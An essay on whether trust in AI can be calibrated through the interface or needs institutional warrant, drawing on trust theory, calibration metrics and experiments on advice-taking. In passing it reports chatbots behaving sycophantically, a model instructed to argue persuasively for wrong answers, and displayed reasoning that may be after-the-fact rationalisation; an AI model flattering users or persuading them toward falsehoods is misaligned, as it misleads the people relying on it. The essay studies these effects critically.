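# Institutional warrant for relying on AI, and the limits of calibrating trust through the interface

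## Trust, reliance, calibration and warrant

Institutional warrant is justification for relying on a system because a competent and accountable body has tested it or vouched for it, rather than because the person relying on it has checked it. Airline passengers and patients taking prescribed drugs depend on this warrant. Few of them could explain why a jet engine or a blood-pressure pill is safe, but their reliance is generally considered reasonable.

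Designers of AI products often add explanations, confidence scores and warnings to the screen, hoping that users will rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants. One objection is that most users lack the time, expertise and feedback to judge a complex system, however good the display. If so, the justification for relying on AI has to come from outside the interaction, through testing and certification, liability law, and professionals who stand between the system and the public. The dispute is hard to follow without a few distinctions, because people use "trust" to mean several things.

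### Trust and reliance

Reliance is acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about the system, while trust is an attitude, the acceptance of vulnerability to another party. *Trust in automation* (2004), by the engineers Lee and See, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will further her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose if it fails. Much research on AI still uses this definition. Lee and See place trust in a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow.

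Circumstances often keep people from relying on a system they trust, and people can also rely on something without trusting it. A machine operator may trust an automatic controller completely and still work by hand because she doesn't have time to switch it on. The philosopher Pettit (2004) gives an example of reliance without trust: the washerwomen of Königsberg could rely on Immanuel Kant to take his afternoon walk at the same time each day, but it would be odd to say that they put their trust in him. An office worker who thinks little of a scheduling program, but whose employer insists on it, also relies on it without trusting it.

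Many philosophers instead treat trust as a kind of reliance, with an extra ingredient that explains why its failure can feel like betrayal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry gives the example of an alarm clock, whose owner relies on it and may be disappointed if it breaks, but has not been betrayed by it. Treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour suits research on AI better, because researchers can then measure them separately.

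People's reported trust in an AI is only loosely connected to how much they rely on it. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) asked 300 people online to imagine working in a university support office and to judge which of 15 students were likely to drop out. A simulated AI gave advice and got 4 of the 15 wrong. Participants' scores on a trust questionnaire afterwards correlated only weakly with how often they had followed the advice (r = 0.25), so reported trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in reliance. People who knew little about universities reported less trust in the system but followed its advice just as much. Participants had nothing real at stake, and the link might be stronger when people do. Even so, a survey showing that people trust a product is poor evidence of how they use it.

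### Calibration

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. People's reliance on a system can differ from their trust in it, so the most important match for safety is between how much they rely on it and how reliable it is for that use.

People can trust automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give examples of both. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Researchers who study AI advice call the first failure over-reliance, which means accepting wrong outputs, and the second under-reliance, which means rejecting correct ones.

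Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking, is one cause of over-reliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes this happening even when contradictory evidence is available. People can also over-rely without this bias, because they may check a wrong answer carefully and still be unable to spot the mistake. A prompt to slow down might help an inattentive expert, but it will do little for a user who wouldn't recognise the error on a second look.

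In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) warns that we cannot tell whether people's trust in a system is calibrated from their behaviour alone. We have to compare how they use the system and respond to its advice with evidence of how good it is. Irlenbusch adds that some people refuse to use AI on principle. A person who wants a human to decide her case may still have an accurate view of the software.

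### A hundred answers

"Match" is also ambiguous. Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. Three users each started with the opposite answer to every question, and must now either accept the system's answer or keep their own. Ann accepts every answer. Ben has heard that the system is 90% accurate, so he accepts 90 answers picked at random and rejects the other 10. Carla accepts the 90 correct answers and rejects the 10 wrong ones.

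| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Final score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Ben (on average) | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82 |
| Carla | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

Ben's acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but he gains nothing by it. Of the 90 answers he accepts, 81 are right, the same 90% he would get by accepting answers blindly. He does worse than Ann because nine in ten of the answers he rejects at random are correct. Someone who accepts a fraction *a* of the answers at random, from a system with accuracy *p*, judges a share *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) of them correctly. Whenever *p* is above one half, that share rises with *a*. So a user who can't tell good answers from bad ones should accept them all or, if ten errors in a hundred are too many, leave the decision to someone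 else.

Carla accepts as many answers as Ben does, but only she can tell case by case when the system is right, an ability called discrimination. Lee and See saw that an average level of trust was not enough, so they added two terms to calibration. Resolution, which they credit to earlier work by Cohen and colleagues, is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Ben's trust is well calibrated on average but has no resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions of the system, or changes in its performance from one moment to the next.

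Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turned the distinction into a measurement. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when it disagrees with her own first answer. (Where the two agree, nobody can tell whom she followed.) They then compare four scores:

- B is the score the person actually gets.
- R is the score of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information.
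- R₀ is the score from a blanket policy of always following the AI or always following the human, whichever does better.
- Rᵐ is the best score anyone could reach at the person's actual reliance level.

The most that case-by-case judgment could add is Δ = R − R₀, and the person's shortfall splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

If the information needed to spot the ten errors is available, R is 100, R₀ is 90 and Δ is 10. Someone who accepts every answer can score at most 90, so Ann has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. Ben has no reliance loss, because someone who accepts 90 answers could score 100. His discrimination loss is 18/10, or 1.8, and a total loss above 1 means that he would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

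Real users have some of Ben's trouble. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance, and participants did follow the AI more than they should have, but this excess reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues' main estimate of R is generous because it treats every outcome in the data as knowable in advance, but a more cautious estimate gave the same conclusion.

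A larger body of data supports the same conclusion. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments, some of them by doctors looking for skin cancer or bowel lesions. When the AI contradicted a person's own judgment, people adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The gap shows that they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, though not very well. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, so people would have been right that often if they had always adopted its advice. By a rough calculation, they were right in about 52%.

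Raees and Papangelis (2026), who review 22 experimental papers in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, would not count Ann's policy as appropriate reliance, because she merely complies with an accurate system. That is a fair description of her skill, but it seems too strict as a test of whether she is justified. If she can't tell good answers from bad, accepting everything is the best she can do. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the ten errors will do and on how she knows that the system is right 90% of the time.

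### Warrant

Warrant means grounds good enough to justify relying on a system for a given use. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) gives an influential account of it for AI. In this account, trust in an AI system is always trust that it will do something in particular, called a contract. A contract might be that a credit-scoring model is accurate, or that it doesn't discriminate by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, and trust is warranted if that trustworthiness causes the trust. To test this, researchers can measure how much people trust the system, make it worse or replace it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

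Jacovi and colleagues describe two ways in which a system's quality can produce trust. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning, when the user understands how it reaches its outputs and the process matches her idea of good reasoning on the subject. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour. Patients may have intrinsic trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies, or extrinsic trust in one who has a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with rigorous exams. Lay users often struggle to gain intrinsic trust, even in simple systems. A reader who doesn't know what good reasoning on the subject looks like gains no intrinsic trust from reading a small decision tree, even though she can follow every step.

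Extrinsic trust is essentially trust in an evaluation, and it needs both the system and the evaluation to be sound. The evidence may come from test sets, from a record in real use, or from what Jacovi and colleagues call proxy, where non-experts rely on the opinion of an expert who has examined the system. Institutional warrant is a form of proxy in which an organisation takes the expert's place. The causal test still applies, but with more steps. The system's quality has to determine the test results, the results have to determine whether the system is certified, and the certificate has to affect what the user does. If the organisation would have certified the system whatever the tests showed, the certificate is almost no evidence of the system's quality.

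Jacovi and colleagues don't explain what makes an expert worth believing, because they treat this as a question of trust between people, which their model leaves aside. Lee and See give part of an answer. They note that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, not because of any one engineer's ability. This fits well with a view described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, which holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only things with wills, a category it extends to firms and government bodies. On this view, a passenger can trust the aviation regulator but can only rely on the aircraft.

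Distrust can also be warranted, when a system is incapable of keeping its contract, and it may be more than a lack of trust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) gave a widely used trust questionnaire to 1,485 people who had watched both trustworthy and untrustworthy AI at work. The answers fitted separate scales for trust and distrust better than a single scale running from one to the other. A warning that only reduces trust may therefore not make people actively wary enough of a bad system.

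### Two hard cases

A user can rely on a good system for a bad reason. Jacovi and colleagues imagine someone who believes a model's predictions because the interface looks polished. The model happens to be accurate, since a well-funded project could afford both good design and good engineering, and nothing goes wrong. The trust is still unwarranted, because it would have been just as strong if the predictions had been inaccurate.

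If money buys both good design and good models, a polished interface makes a good model somewhat more likely. But any competitor can get the same polish by hiring a designer, and once enough of them do, it stops being evidence. A user who would be reassured by any official-looking seal has a similar problem. Her trust depends on the system's quality only if somebody keeps such seals off bad systems, and she can't see from the screen whether anybody does.

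The other case is a user who relies on a certified system that later proves faulty. The causal definition awkwardly implies that this trust was unwarranted all along, however careful the certifier and the user had been. The system could never have kept its contract, so trustworthiness cannot have caused the trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust that is justified, for example because it rests on good evidence, from trust that is well-grounded because the trusted party really is trustworthy. The user of the certified system had justified trust that was not well-grounded, and the admirer of the polished interface had the reverse. Warrant, in the sense of grounds good enough to act on, belongs with justification, because people have to decide with what they can know at the time and cannot use a standard that they could meet only by luck.

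Whether a certificate gives such grounds depends largely on why testing missed the fault. If competent testers with proper access missed a rare defect, the user had institutional warrant until the defect was discovered. If the testers never examined the function that failed, or took the manufacturer's word for it, she never had institutional warrant, though she may be blameless because she had no way to find out. Some apparent faults fall within the certified standard. A system certified as 90% accurate still meets its contract if it gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. A user harmed by one of those errors has a complaint about where the certifier set the standard.

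## The argument that users cannot calibrate for themselves

The case for institutional warrant starts from the claim that most people can't check AI systems for themselves. In steps:

1. Relying on an AI system for a given use is justified only if someone has adequate grounds for judging it reliable for that use.
2. To hold those grounds personally, a user needs time, expertise and feedback on whether the system's outputs were right.
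3. Most users of complex AI systems lack at least one of these.
4. Interfaces cannot supply what is missing.
5. Institutions can obtain the grounds and pass them on.

So for such uses, the warrant must come from institutions.

Experiments can test the claims about what users lack and what interfaces can add. The rest of the argument draws on older work about how laypeople depend on experts.

### Believing on someone else's evidence

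In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) observes that he believes countless things without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could collect the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He concludes that a layperson is justified in believing something if she has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for it. Anyone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Scientists also depend on one another. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

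This kind of justification requires that a chain of people relying on one another end with someone who actually holds the evidence. With AI, that is whoever has tested the system for the use in question. People who only assume that somebody else has tested it don't supply that evidence, however many of them there are. The layperson also needs some way to identify the experts. Hardwig accepts that a layperson without one cannot rationally defer to anyone, and that when the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgment if she can.

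Some philosophers would reject even the first premise. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, as Goldman (2001) describes their view in *Experts*, hold that people may accept what they are told unless they have stronger reasons not to, even if they know nothing about the speaker. It is doubtful that this default covers machines, and it would not help much if it did. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, point out that language models can produce coherent, authoritative-sounding answers even when they are making things up. Anyone who knows this has a reason to want further support for an answer before accepting it.

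### A precedent in consumer law

Lawmakers have long relied on the idea that better information will let ordinary people protect themselves. They often require lenders, doctors and sellers to give people standard information before they decide, a technique called mandated disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reviewed research on the technique across many fields and concluded that it regularly fails.

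People often don't read what they are given. About 1 in 1,000 online shoppers scrolled through the contract terms, and those who did spent a median of 29 seconds on pages that averaged over 2,000 words. One software company promised $1,000 in its licence agreement to a user who responded, and the first response came after four months and 3,000 downloads. People who do pay attention often fail to understand. Breast cancer patients in a large study had consulted many sources and thought survival rates were important, but fewer than half understood those rates.

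The most telling case for AI designers is a study in which researchers tried very hard to help patients understand how health plans' payments to doctors create conflicts of interest. They mailed patients an explanation, then telephoned to quiz them and repeat the main points. Patients learned a good deal, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions correctly.

This precedent applies well to one-off warnings, terms of use and published documentation, but less well to a confidence score beside every answer, which is short, arrives when the user needs it, and appears often enough that she might learn what it means. Ben-Shahar and Schneider themselves concede that people become expert at decisions they make regularly, and that very simple information can work. Hygiene grades in Los Angeles County restaurant windows, for example, seem to have influenced diners and led restaurants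 to clean up. A critic in The Regulatory Review accused Ben-Shahar and Schneider of overreaching by ignoring the many situations in which disclosure does seem to work.

The hygiene grade is an awkward example for both sides. It works by showing customers a letter, but the letter is useful only because an inspector has checked the kitchen. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible if it says that interfaces cannot supply the missing grounds *by themselves*, since they can still pass on what an institution has found.

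### Why assessing each AI does not scale

*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) gives the fullest statement of the institutional view for AI. Knowles and Richards argue against a model of trust borrowed from research on workplaces. In that model, a person forms beliefs about another party's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to accept the risk, acts, and revises her beliefs based on the results.

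Knowles and Richards argue that members of the public face obstacles at every stage of calibrating their trust in AI. They lack the expertise to assess how developers built a system, can't monitor its behaviour if they don't know it is there, and can't weigh risks they don't understand. Often a bank or an employer has already made the choice for them. These problems get worse as the number of systems grows, because each new one would need its own assessment and continued monitoring, while the time a person has for this stays the same.

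Modern societies have met this problem before, and Knowles and Richards take their answer from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. People who deal with a large, impersonal system such as medicine do not inspect it. They trust that it has working safeguards of its own. Giddens describes three dimensions of such a system:

- Signification is its shared language of symbols, such as the white coat that marks a doctor.
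- Legitimation is its norms, which people see upheld when the system punishes those who break them.
- Domination is the power to enforce the norms, through control over resources and over other people.

The public meets the system's representatives at what Giddens calls access points. Their conduct there, or "facework", shows outsiders whether the rules are real. For AI, these representatives include developers, legislators and regulators.

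Visible sanctions matter because norms lose their legitimacy if nobody suffers for breaking them. Knowles and Richards want authorities to announce publicly when they have found a harmful AI and had it withdrawn. They also want developers to write documentation for outside auditors, and regulators to build up a body of decisions on particular systems, much like case law. They don't expect the public to read the documentation or the decisions. They think that explaining an AI's inner workings to the public would erode trust, because it implies that ordinary people are supposed to judge the system themselves. The public needs to know instead that somebody has the skill and resources to examine AI, and the authority to act on the results.

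Sanctions are useful evidence for a user as well as a source of trust. When a product loses its certificate, she has some reason to believe that the certifier doesn't approve everything. A lack of sanctions is harder to interpret, since the products could be safe or the regulator could be lax.

The paper is mostly about how to promote trust, which weakens it as support for institutional *warrant*. Some of the facework it recommends, such as telling stories of AI doing good, could raise trust even if the regulator did its job badly. Knowles and Richards reply that trying to earn trust forces an organisation to become more trustworthy, but an organisation might find publicity cheaper. Their claim that the public distrusts AI more from a lack of regulation than from a lack of understanding also rests on sociological theory, not on a survey or experiment.

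### Does the conclusion follow?

Suppose that users can't judge complex AI and that interfaces can't make up the difference. It does not follow that users have warrant from institutions. Perhaps nobody has adequate grounds, in which case the right response is not to rely on the AI. The fifth premise is there to exclude this possibility, but it says only that institutions *can* obtain the grounds. A user has institutional warrant only if some institution has in fact done so for the system and use in question. The argument therefore supports a conditional conclusion: if these users have warrant at all, it comes from institutions. For a medical chatbot that no one competent has tested, the same reasoning tells people to leave it alone. (What counts as adequate depends on the stakes, and a film recommendation needs very little.)

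The "must" in the conclusion also does not follow, because users could look elsewhere. The obvious alternative is the developer, which has time, expertise and more data than anyone. Its evidence may be excellent, but users cannot tell. Hardwig allows laypeople to refuse to defer to experts who have an interest in the outcome, and they have good reason to do so. In a study Goldman cites, 38% of nonprofit-funded research reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The fifth premise therefore needs institutions that are competent and either independent of the developer or at least answerable to someone else.

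The other possibility is that users can work out for themselves whom to believe.

### Can novices judge experts?

Goldman thinks Hardwig makes the layperson's trust look blind. A novice may be unable to assess an expert's reasons, but she can still have reasons to think one expert is more credible than a rival. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track record. He had human experts in mind, and not all five kinds carry over to AI.

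**Arguments.** A novice watching a debate can't check the technical claims, but she may notice that one side answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman accepts this as indirect evidence of expertise, but warns that a quick and smooth delivery may only reflect coaching. Such evidence is of little use with chatbots, since their wrong answers can be as fluent as their right ones. Displaying their reasoning does not solve the problem. Marchal and colleagues note that the displayed reasoning may be a rationalisation after the fact instead of a record of how the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links displayed reasoning to people seeing the AI as intellectually superior and deferring to it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adds that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that can reveal when a human expert is struggling.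 Chatbots do sometimes hedge, but this helps only if they hedge more often when they are wrong.

**Agreement.** Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory that a second opinion may be worth nothing. Let *H* be a claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for two sources each asserting it. Then:

odds on *H* after hearing both = prior odds × [P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

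If the second source is as likely to echo the first when the first is wrong as when it is right, the last factor is 1 and the echo adds nothing. Suppose that each of two chatbots asserts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and that the user starts at even odds. One assertion takes her to 90% confidence. A second, from a fully independent chatbot, should take her to about 99%, but one from a copy of the first leaves her at 90%. If the second chatbot repeats 95% of the first one's true claims and 60% of its false ones, she should stop at about 93%. Marchal and colleagues warn that models trained on overlapping data for similar objectives may converge, so real chatbots could well be closer to the copy than to the independent source. A user has no good way to find out how close. (Coady, in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's general principle about non-independent opinions, though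 he agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea.)

Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, in which established experts vouch for a newcomer. A credential for an AI would work the same way, so it would be a form of institutional warrant. Marchal and colleagues argue that specialised AI systems should meet agreed thresholds of competence before widespread deployment. Bias is often the easiest thing for a novice to learn about. Lange observes that an AI is free of the social and economic pressures on a human expert, but the company that sells it is not. Every vendor wants customers, so knowing this rarely helps anyone choose between two products.

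Goldman thinks a track record may be a novice's best evidence. In 2001 only someone with special knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, and a novice can establish this without learning any astronomy. So the second premise is too strict. A user who gets prompt, clear feedback can judge a system without expertise, much as a driver can judge a navigation app without knowing how it plans routes.

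How much a track record helps users judge an AI depends on how often they find out that an answer was wrong. A new version may also behave differently from the one that earned the record. But thousands of people use the same version at once, so their experience, if someone pools it, could build a record much faster than any one doctor's patients could. Customer ratings do this without a certifier on sites like eBay, where buyers can tell whether they got what they paid for. They are much less useful for a diagnosis that the patient cannot check.

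Goldman calls his conclusion mixed, and he ends by asking what kinds of intermediaries could make novices' trust less blind. His reply to Hardwig therefore does not refute most of the institutional argument. It shows that users of some systems can get warrant from results they can see, but several of the other signs are either weak for AI or depend on someone else's testing.

Lange's rules for deferring to a reliable AI divide in a similar way. A user should not defer if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparable authority disagrees, or if she knows something relevant that the system has probably not considered. She may be the only person who can apply the last rule, but she can apply the first only if someone has validated the system and told her where its domain ends.

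### Choosing an AI and being subject to one

Knowles and Richards wrote in 2021 that the public are not users of AI but are "subject to" it. This is no longer generally true, because millions of people now turn to chatbots for information and advice, as Marchal and colleagues note. Many people are both users of AI and subject to it, and the argument applies differently to each role.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and acts on its answer is relying on it, and she can stop if she has no good grounds for continuing. When an employer's software screens out a job applicant, the employer, not the applicant, has relied on the software. The applicant needs to know whether the employer was justified in relying on it to judge her, and what she can do if it wasn't. Calibrating trust through the interface cannot help her, because she never sees the interface. The case for outside checks is therefore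 stronger for her than for the chatbot user, and it doesn't depend on her lacking time or expertise, since even an expert with time to spare would have no way to examine the system.

Unlike the employer, the applicant also needs a way to contest the decision. A certificate that justifies the employer's reliance does little to help her if her case is one of the few the software gets wrong. Knowles and Richards leave room for such challenges, because they expect lawsuits by members of the public to help establish what counts as acceptable AI. If nobody has adequate grounds for judging the software reliable, the duty not to rely on it falls on the employer, because the applicant is not relying on it.

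## Feedback: what users can learn from their own experience

Users can judge a system by its track record only if they get ground-truth feedback, meaning they find out soon after acting whether its answers were right. One premise of the institutional argument is that users without this feedback will struggle to calibrate their reliance on the system. Experiments can test this premise directly.

### Learning from an advisor's mistakes

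Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, and published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The questions were so hard that students in the first two experiments got about 49% right, no better than guessing.

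Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model with hidden instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations the advisor was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth it argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. The table gives the share who switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

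| Participant's first answer | Feedback | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people followed a model with a bad record much less often. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. The "unsure" rows come from two separate experiments, with 123 and 128 students, so the groups might have differed in other ways. The third experiment dealt with this by randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not. It was also a harder test for the model, because everyone who switched gave up a correct answer, and on average they had been 95% sure of it.

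Even with feedback, people adjusted only partly. After seeing the model get four out of four questions wrong, 61% of unsure participants still took its advice on the fifth, compared with the roughly 40% that Jones and colleagues estimated would have switched by chance. These participants rated the model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so many of them relied on a system they did not trust. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail: a person's stated belief about the AI may not change, may change too little, or may change without affecting what they do.

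In the third experiment, about half the students got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The hint named an answer but gave no reasons. Far fewer students followed the hints, but the source's past accuracy had much the same effect. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversation therefore seems to make a model more persuasive whether or not it has been accurate.

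The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, using 386 American adults recruited online. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across conversations, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. When the model had a perfect record, 90% of participants switched to its final answer, compared with 55% when it had been right only half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason is that the humans often explained correct answers badly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the correct answer, compared with about 5% for the model.

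In the first conversation, before the model had any track record, it persuaded participants who disagreed with it 83% of the time. Their trust started high and fell after bad experiences. If this holds outside the laboratory, new chatbot users are more likely to start by relying on the chatbot too much than too little.

Participants in these short tasks had no money at stake and were told not to look anything up, though a worried user could. All the no-feedback results come from students at one American university. Five conversations in one sitting may be a poor guide to months of use, and a model told to argue for a falsehood may behave differently from one that makes a mistake without being told to. On the other hand, a system that is always wrong should be unusually easy to catch.

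### Knowing the subject

Earlier research found that people can sometimes recognise good advice without ever learning the answers. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), people estimated the dates of historical events and saw an advisor's estimates, and they could tell better advisors from worse ones without feedback. According to Jones and colleagues, Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that someone who knows roughly when the US constitution was signed will notice that 1450 is absurd and that 1778 is close. They also suggested that an advisor who offers a range of 900 years plainly doesn't know the date.

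*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) found the same thing in a simpler task. Its 46 participants judged 500 times which of two boxes contained more dots, with advice from four simulated advisors who were right either 60% or 80% of the time. The more accurate advisors had more influence even among participants who got no feedback.

Pescetelli and Yeung think that people use agreement as a stand-in for feedback. If a person is right with probability *a*, an advisor is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, then on a two-choice question:

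chance of agreeing = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Participants were right about 71% of the time, so they would agree with the better advisors on about 63% of judgments and with the worse ones on about 54%. That difference is small, but they had about a hundred judgments with each advisor to notice it. They could also make it clearer by giving more weight to the cases they felt sure about.

The formula also helps to explain why Jones and colleagues found nothing similar. Someone who is right half the time has a 50% chance of agreeing with the advisor, however good the advisor is, and the participants were right about half the time. Jones and colleagues had also arranged for the advisor to agree with each participant in exactly two of the first four conversations. Participants' confidence was little help either, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. So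 these experiments show what happens to people who have neither feedback nor much knowledge of the subject, a narrower result than the title suggests.

In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) let 360 people choose their advisor. In the dots task, people chose the more accurate advisor 57% of the time without feedback. On questions about historical dates, which participants answered correctly only 59% of the time, they showed no reliable preference for the more accurate advisor until they received feedback.

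Users who judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them will overrate one that shares their mistakes or tells them what they want to hear. Jaquiery and Yeung offered people a choice between an accurate advisor and an agreeable one. With feedback, participants chose the accurate one 83% of the time, but without it they had no consistent preference. Chatbots can be very agreeable. In the test conversations in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-5 averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

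Users may also spot a mistake without drawing the right lesson from it. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, students without feedback resisted false claims more than true ones during the first four conversations, but those who had heard only false claims were no warier of the model in the fifth. Knowledge can therefore partly replace feedback, but the many people who consult an AI because they don't know the answer are the least likely to have it.

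### How many answers are enough?

Most of these experiments asked people to tell very good advisors from very bad ones. Real products often differ much less, and a user may need to know whether a system is wrong one time in twenty or one time in a hundred.

Suppose she checks *n* answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small:

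(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it when no cases of a side effect appear in a trial. Thirty answers without an error put the error rate below about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 such answers, so someone who checks five a week would need 60 weeks. If she finds one error, she needs about 475 answers, or 95 weeks. Even a system that is wrong once in 200 answers has only a 22% chance of getting 300 right in a row.

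The rule also assumes that she would have noticed every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that when researchers report no side effects, readers should ask how hard the researchers looked for them. If a user catches only half of a system's errors and finds none in 300 answers, she can conclude only that its error rate is below 2%, rather than below 1%. The bound also holds only for questions like the ones she checked.

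Telling a good system from an excellent one is just as slow. A system that is 99% accurate gets 20 answers in a row right 82% of the time, and one that is 95% accurate does so 36% of the time. Twenty correct answers therefore favour the better system by only about 2.3 to 1, so a user who began with even odds should be about 70% sure that she has the better one. She can rule out a bad system much faster, because the same 20 answers favour a 99% system over a 70% one by about 1,000 to 1. The difference between 95% and 99% accuracy hardly matters for restaurant tips but could matter a great deal for drug doses.

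A single error is much stronger evidence about a system's accuracy than a single success. An error is five times as likely from a system that is 95% accurate as from one that is 99% accurate, so it cancels out about 39 correct answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, which is to some extent justified by this difference. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five confidently wrong answers reduced people's trust over many later interactions. When the errors were confined to one type of question, trust sensibly fell for that type.

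### When the system changes

Strictly speaking, an update resets a user's count of error-free uses, because those uses were of the old version. The old record carries over in full only if the new version gets right everything the old one did. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They retrained simple models on much more data to predict reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths. All the new models were more accurate overall, but their compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%.

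Bansal and colleagues also tested how such changes affect users. Online workers played a game in which an AI labelled objects as defective or not, and they could accept its label or pay to work out the answer. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern players could learn, such as always failing on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new ones, they did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn when to trust the AI.

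Users may not realise that there is anything to relearn. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) had 252 people search for matches to Civil War portraits with one of two face-recognition models, chosen at random for each search. The newer model was much better at ranking the right faces near the top. After each search, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous search, and they were right 49% of the time. They knew that the model might have changed, which most people using a product don't think about.

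Chatbot companies give users little help with this. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) looked at seven companies that offer both a chatbot and direct access for programmers, and found that none disclosed which dated version of its model was running the chatbot. Even programmers can lose track of which version they are using. One DeepSeek model name covered ten documented releases in 19 months, or about one every eight weeks. At that pace, someone who checks five answers a week would see about 41 from each version. If all 41 were right, that would be enough to put the version's error rate below about 7%.

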